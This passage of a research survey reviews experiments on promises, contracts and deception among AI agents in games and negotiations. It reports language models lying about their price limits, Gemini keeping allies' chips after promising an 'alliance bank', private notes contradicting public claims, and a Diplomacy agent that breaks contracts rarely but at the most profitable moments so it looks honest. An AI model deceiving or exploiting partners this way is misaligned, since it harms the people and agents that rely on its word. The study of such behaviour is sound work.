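So Long Sucker is a four-player game that involves promises. John Nash and three other game theorists designed it in 1950 so that nobody can win without eventually betraying an ally. Players take turns playing coloured chips. A forum post from January 2026 describes 162 games among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B.

Gemini often invited other players to put their chips in an "alliance bank" and promised to return them later. It then announced that the bank had closed and kept the chips. Taking turns in the open didn't protect its allies, because Gemini had promised a later move. Once the allies had handed over their chips, they were in the same position as an agent that has uploaded its repair records and is waiting for its partner to do the same.

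The post also reports 107 cases where a model's private notes contradicted what it told the others. This count is a poor basis for comparing the models because GPT-OSS never used the private channel in 146 games, so it may have lied just as often without leaving a note.

When four copies of Gemini played each other, the alliance bank disappeared. Over 16 games, they repeatedly referred to a scheme for taking turns fairly, and each won about a quarter of the time. The order and visibility of the moves were the same as before, so something else must have caused the change, perhaps the strength of the opponents or how they responded to offers.

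This informal report shows that language models still make and break promises when everyone can see the moves. It has no version with simultaneous moves, so it can't show whether visible turns made false promises more or less common.

### Negotiations in which nobody can break the deal

Bargaining tests look more like the work that firms might give to AI agents. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had language models negotiate cases from a business-school course, such as a job offer or a property sale. The agents take turns sending messages for up to six rounds. If they reach a deal, each submits the final terms in a fixed format, and a program checks that the two versions match and converts the terms into payoffs.

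An agent can therefore back out before the program confirms a deal, but it can't accept the benefits and then fail to deliver. If it backs out, both sides get what they would have had without an agreement. A formatting error can have the same effect, so a failed deal isn't good evidence of bad faith. Claude Opus 4.5 produced valid output only 68% of the time, and it often failed because it added an explanation to otherwise correct terms.

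The benchmark does measure lying during the talks. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of 40%, GPT-5.2 of 34% and Grok 4 of 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues, but 50% when the two sides negotiated only over price. The researchers suggest that in price-only negotiations, agents rely more on claims the other side can't check, such as what something cost or what a rival has offered. Agents that lied more than their opponents tended to win a slightly larger share of the gains.

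In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer agent and a seller agent bargain over several rounds. In each round, they independently submit a price and a message instead of taking turns. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, the sale goes through at the midpoint. The deal is again automatic, so neither agent can break it.

The researchers tested five models in negotiations where only one agent knew both sides' price limits, and had GPT-5.2 rate how truthfully that agent described its own limit. In one example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price. The better-informed agents were regularly dishonest, but they still got the smaller share of the gains with all five models, whether they were buying or selling. Training the agents to make more money made them stronger bargainers and less honest.

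A transcript from either test could still show an agent breaking a promise about its own future action, such as a buyer that writes "I won't go above $1.50" and then bids $1.70. Counting these reversals would show how seriously to take a declared final offer, but not whether an agent delivers what it has agreed to.

Measuring that would take a step after the deal in which the agents decide whether to carry it out. Miceli-Barone and colleagues give the example of a bag of rice worth $2 to the buyer and $1 to the seller, with a fair price of $1.50. If both sides deliver, each gains $0.50. But the buyer could save $1.50 by not paying, and the seller could save $1 by keeping the rice. The agents would then face a Prisoner's Dilemma, which automatic settlement removes.

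With that step added, researchers could compare sealed choices with visible ones after the same negotiation. They could also vary who goes first. If the seller ships first, the buyer can gain $1.50 by cheating, but if the buyer pays first, the seller can gain only $1. Since people repay cooperation less often when it costs them more, having the buyer pay first should give the side that moves second less reason to break the deal.

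## Binding and conditional commitments in learning agents

In the bargaining tests, a program settled every deal automatically, so the agents couldn't break one. Other researchers have let agents decide whether to bind themselves, and some have then switched enforcement off to see what changed. Their experiments are relevant to whether the order of moves still matters once an agent can't break its promises.

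### Diplomacy deals that bind

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave Diplomacy agents two ways to make contracts about the next turn. The agents had learned to play the version without messages through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards for good results. They did no further learning once the contracts were added.

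Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, each pair of players has only one possible contract, a peace agreement that forbids either player to move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect only if both players propose it, so neither has to make an offer and wait for an answer.

In the Propose-Choose protocol, every player first proposes one contract to each of the others, specifying what both sides' units will do next turn. Each player then considers up to 12 contracts, six that it proposed and six that it received, but can choose only one partner. A contract binds two players only if both choose it. Two players can also say that they would accept either of the contracts they proposed to each other. If they rank the two differently, the program picks one at random, so neither player gets its preferred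 contract just by proposing first.

To find deals both sides would accept, the agents simulate the next turn under possible contracts and look for the Nash bargaining solution, the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose one contract would raise France's chance of winning by 8 percentage points and Germany's by 1, while another would raise them by 3 and 4. The agents prefer the second because 3 × 4 is more than 8 × 1, even though the first has the larger total gain. A player that proposed the lopsided contract would also risk losing its partner to a better offer.

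With binding Propose-Choose contracts, agents won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. With peace contracts, they won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of other players that could make deals.

### When the deals stop binding

Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. Even agents that chose their moves by simple methods won almost three times as often as agents that kept every contract. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes two kinds of contract-breaking agents. Simple Deviators move as if they had never agreed to anything. Conditional Deviators choose the best move assuming their partner will keep its side of the deal, and they did far better than Simple Deviators.

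Players in these games submitted their orders secretly and simultaneously. But a Propose-Choose contract lists the partner's exact orders, so an agent that expects its partner to obey the contract can plan as if it had already seen them, which gives it the advantage of moving second. Secrecy therefore offers little protection to an agent that has promised a specific move and is known to keep its promises.

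The researchers also built agents that respond to broken contracts. Binary Negotiators stop making contracts with an agent that has broken one, and Sanctioning Agents change their own goals to reduce that agent's chances of winning. Both responses reduced the benefit of breaking contracts, and sanctions reduced it more. When most players used sanctions, Simple Deviators won less often than agents that always kept their contracts.

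The last agent in the study, the Learned Deviator, adapted to the sanctions over many games. It broke a contract only when the immediate gain was large and its partner had little power to retaliate, so its occasional breaches came late in the game. It honoured more than 99.7% of its contracts and still did slightly better than the Sanctioning Agents. A partner that judged it by how often it broke contracts would have found it almost perfectly honest, because that rate doesn't measure how much each breach was worth.

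Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, as it did in the repeated repair-records deal. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents isn't completely stable, since an agent that keeps learning has a reason to stop punishing. An enforced contract binds an agent whether or not its partner is willing to retaliate.

### Propose, commit, act

Zhu and colleagues, who proved that commitments binding only if everyone commits can support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, also trained agents to use them. In their Markov Commitment Game, every round has three steps:

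1. Each agent sees the state of the game and proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit.
3. If every agent has committed, the game carries out the proposed actions. If any agent has declined, all of them choose freely.

The agents act simultaneously within each step, so no agent sees another's proposal, decision to commit or free choice before making its own. Between steps, they learn only what everyone has proposed and whether the deal has gone through.

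In the repair-records deal, agents that have both proposed to share can safely commit, as they could with a contract that binds only if both sign. If A has proposed to share and B has proposed to withhold, A would earn 0 under the deal and 1 without it, so A declines. B therefore gains nothing by proposing to withhold. B also cannot propose to share and then withhold under the deal, because the deal binds B to the action it proposed.

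Each agent proposes only its own part, so the agents don't have to pick the same contract from a large set. As with sealed signatures, they can still miss a good deal if each expects the other to hold back.

### How the agents learn to make deals

Zhu and colleagues call their training method differentiable commitment learning. Each agent learns how to propose, when to commit and what to do if there is no deal. For a given set of proposals, its expected payoff is

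$$V_i = q\,Q_i(m) + (1-q)\,Q_i(a),$$

where *q* is the probability that everyone commits, $Q_i(m)$ is what agent *i* expects if the game carries out the proposals, and $Q_i(a)$ is what it expects if the agents choose freely. When both maintenance agents have proposed to share, this is 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*.

An agent can raise *q* by committing more often, or by proposing something its partner is more likely to accept. With most learning methods, an agent treats the others as part of its environment and so overlooks the second option. In this method, each agent calculates how a small change in its proposal would change the others' willingness to commit, and adjusts the proposal to take this into account. Commitment is a yes-or-no decision, so the method uses a smooth approximation of it during training. In one version the agents have access to one another's decision rules, and in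 another they estimate those rules from behaviour.

An optional penalty discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no deal. Zhu and colleagues argue that the agents remain self-interested because they can still reject any deal. But the penalty also makes each agent consider its partners' losses when it proposes a deal, so the results without the penalty are better evidence about purely selfish agents.

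The researchers compared their method with three others, averaging ten training runs for each. The table shows what happened in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Training method | Help the agents had | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable commitment learning | Deals that bind only if both commit | Both cooperated |
| Independent learning | None | Both defected |
| Mediator that maximises total payoff | Agents could let it act for them | Second-best result |
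| The same mediator, with constraints to keep agents willing to use it | Agents could let it act for them | Never settled on either outcome |
| Contracts with payments | Agents could agree to transfer rewards | Both defected |

The last method comes from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022). Zhu and colleagues attribute the method's failure to the lack of a suitable, hand-designed set of contracts, so their result isn't strong evidence against payments in general.

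The successful agents learned to make binding deals, but they didn't become more trustworthy when no deal was in force. Their probability of cooperating then fell to zero. They also learned to accept a deal in which their partner cooperated and they defected, and to refuse one in which the roles were reversed.

### Yielding first, and contributing nothing

Zhu and colleagues tested their method on a repeated game that is a harder test of promises. In each round, each agent either yields or takes. If one takes and the other yields, the taker gains 2 and the yielder loses 1. Otherwise, both get 0. No deal about a single round can benefit both agents, but if they alternate, each gains 1 over two rounds.

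To alternate, one agent must yield first and rely on the other to yield next, even though the other would do better to take again. The researchers therefore let the agents commit to several rounds at once, and the agents learned to alternate. Over the game's 16 rounds, with each round worth 1% less than the one before, the agent that takes first earns about 7.54 and the other about 7.32. Because the commitments are enforced, the agent that yields first no longer risks the other taking again, and it earns only slightly less for having to wait.

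A different kind of inequality appeared in larger groups. In a public goods game, agents could contribute to a pool that grew by half. Groups of two, three, five and ten unanimously accepted at least 99% of their joint proposals, and their total gains averaged 1.00, 1.49, 1.99 and 3.66, respectively. If each contribution is 1 and the agents share the pool equally, as is usual in this game, each contributor adds 0.5 to the total. The totals then imply that everyone contributed in groups of two and three, but only about four agents did in groups of five and seven in groups of ten.

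Those are also the smallest numbers that leave each contributor better off. With seven contributors among ten agents, each agent gets 1.05 from the pool. A contributor gains only 0.05 after subtracting its contribution, while an agent that contributes nothing gains the full 1.05. The contributors still prefer this to having no deal, so they commit. Some agents therefore gain about twenty times as much as others, even though no agent has broken a promise or proposed first.

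### Four ways to support cooperation

Language models can also design the rules that bind them. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game and a trust game. They chose simultaneously in every game, even the trust game, where the investor usually goes first.

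The researchers compared four ways to support cooperation:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see what happened in the last three.
- **Reputation:** players change partners each round and see their new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the history of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, and its choice depends on who else has done so. They know its full plan in advance.
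- **Contracts:** players can agree to make payments to one another that depend on what each does.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposes a design, and then all the agents vote. If designs tie, the program picks one of them at random. Each agent then decides whether to accept the winning contract or use the winning mediator.

A payment contract can make the order of moves irrelevant. Suppose the maintenance agents agree that whoever withholds must pay the other 2.5. If B shares, A earns 3 by sharing and 2.5 by withholding. If B withholds, A earns 2.5 by sharing but only 1 if it also withholds, because the two payments cancel out. A earns more by sharing whatever B does, so it should share whether it moves first, second or at the same time as B.

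In the table, a score of 0 is what players earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation with fuller history | 0.23 | Not calculated |
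| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the version of reputation with the fuller history can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences in cooperation come from how the models used these mechanisms. Reputation worked badly partly because the models didn't reward good behaviour. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. Repetition did much better, although it isn't binding.

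Contracts can fail because no agent proposes a good one. In the public goods game, proposed contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did 94% of the time. In the trust game, most models' proposals gave players sufficient reason to cooperate only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude. When agents voted on mediators instead, GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to use the winning one, even when they would have done better by using it.

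Scores also differed widely between models, even when the average was high. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Gemini could have gained the extra through payments or by defecting against partners that cooperated. Either way, voting on proposals didn't ensure an equal split.

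### Contracts that language models negotiate

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies models that have to bargain over the terms of a contract, whereas the models in CoopEval voted on complete designs. Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. Red starts without blue chips and Blue without red ones, so on many boards they need each other's help.

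In the main version, one player can promise to pay for some of the other's later steps. Nothing enforces these promises, so a player that has already received help can refuse to return it. Before the game starts, the players can also negotiate a contract over up to eight messages, with Red always speaking first. Wyse and colleagues tried three kinds:

- **Tile contracts** list the squares that each player will pay for. A program transfers the chips automatically, and a player that has run out of the promised chips scores 0.
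- **Points contracts** require a player that reaches the goal to give the other up to 20 points.
- **Natural-language contracts** consist of the negotiation itself. Another language model reads it before each move and decides whether the agreement covers that move.

GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. The prompt told them to be selfish. All six are well behind the current leading models, so newer models might write better contracts.

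| Average across models | No contract | Tile contract | Points contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players reached the goal | 60% | 79% | 62% | 57% |
| Share of the highest possible joint score | 77% | 89% | 78% | 75% |
| Unenforced promises broken | 32% | 29% | 30% | 33% |

Tile contracts helped most. With them, the models made 38% fewer unenforced promises but broke nearly the same share of those they made. Signing a binding contract evidently didn't make the models more reliable about anything the contract didn't cover.

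On boards where both players needed help, natural-language contracts reduced the share of games in which both finished from 61% to 46%. The model that enforced the contracts doesn't seem to have caused this. It wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, although that check wouldn't have caught moves it wrongly refused. Natural-language and tile contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, when the players needed help with four. Players with natural-language contracts seem to have relied on them even though they didn't cover enough squares. They proposed fewer than half as many additional deals as players with tile contracts, and when they declined a deal, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile contracts.

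Points contracts change the players' incentives. Suppose Red will get 10 points if Blue reaches the goal, and Blue needs one more red chip to get there. Red loses only 5 points by handing over the chip, so it gains by keeping its promise. On boards where one player controlled the squares next to the goal, that player could finish and then abandon its partner. Points contracts reduced that player's rate of broken promises from 30% to 21%, a modest improvement given how directly they reward helping.

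A contract can also leave agents worse off. On boards where both players needed help, two copies of Haiku reached the maximum average score of 70 each without a contract, because they almost always kept their promises. With a tile contract, they averaged 65.

### Promises that gradually become binding

An agent's commitment can fall somewhere between an empty promise and a fully binding one. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, had people play a version of the Weakest Link game, in which everyone's payoff depends on the lowest effort in the group. Players could talk while gradually committing themselves to what they said. This led to higher payoffs and more efficient outcomes than several kinds of nonbinding talk.

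A simplified two-player example shows why gradual commitment might help. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets three times the lower effort minus twice its own. If A commits to an effort of 5 all at once and B does nothing, A loses 10. Now suppose A and B take turns raising a binding minimum by one. Once both have reached level 3, each earns 3. If A then commits to 4, it risks reducing its payoff to 1, but B can raise its own payoff from 3 to 4 by matching. B has the same incentive to match at every level, so both continue to 5.

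In the exchange of ten repair records, small steps gave selfish agents no reason to begin because the last sender gained by stopping. Here, the last player gains by matching, so the players carry out the final step and the earlier ones too. Going first doesn't give A a larger share either, because both players end up with 5.

Binding promises can reduce cooperation. In an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, people cooperated less when they could publicly commit to their actions, possibly because a binding promise to cooperate unconditionally invites exploitation. Zhu and colleagues point out that no such one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once.

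### Swapping the first mover

Wyse and colleagues also paired different models and ran each pair in both orders, on boards where both players needed help. Red negotiates and moves first, so swapping the roles shows how going first affects the results. The players take turns either way, so the test can't compare sequential with simultaneous moves. Each row of the table covers 20 games between GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen model.

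| Contract | First mover | GPT-4.1's average score | Qwen's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| None | Qwen | 3.2 | 51.5 |
| Tile contract | GPT-4.1 | 54.0 | 47.2 |
| Tile contract | Qwen | 48.5 | 65.2 |

Without a contract, Qwen did well when it went first, because it used GPT-4.1's help to reach the goal and then stopped cooperating. When Qwen went second, it rejected the trades that both players needed. Qwen broke nearly all its promises in either order. GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43 promises when Qwen went first, but only 6 of 22 when GPT-4.1 went first. GPT-4.1 may have been responding to Qwen's refusals, since against Haiku, which kept every promise, it kept 78% of its own when going first and 70% when going second.

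With a tile contract, the program carried out the promised transfers, so neither model could refuse to make them. Order had much less effect on the scores, but going first was still worth 18 points to Qwen and 5.5 to GPT-4.1. Between GPT-4.1 and Haiku, it was worth only about 1 point to either. The large difference for Qwen could reflect a weaker model's difficulty in responding to another model's proposal, though 20 games are too few to be sure.

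Enforcement can remove the effect of order on whether agents keep the promises a contract covers, but order can still affect which promises they make. In points contracts, Red secured about 60% of the points the players agreed to transfer, even on boards where neither player had the stronger position. Tile contracts came out nearly even, perhaps because working out which squares are worth asking for is harder than asking for more points.

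Bargaining power can matter more than speaking first. When two copies of GPT-4.1 played on boards where only Blue needed help, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points if they could see each other's positions and 5.1 if they couldn't. Red spoke first in both cases, so the extra 7.8 points came from knowing how much Blue depended on the deal. Drawing lots to decide who proposes first, or choosing at random between two sealed proposals, would give both agents the same chance of benefiting from the order, but it wouldn't help an agent whose partner knows it can't manage alone.
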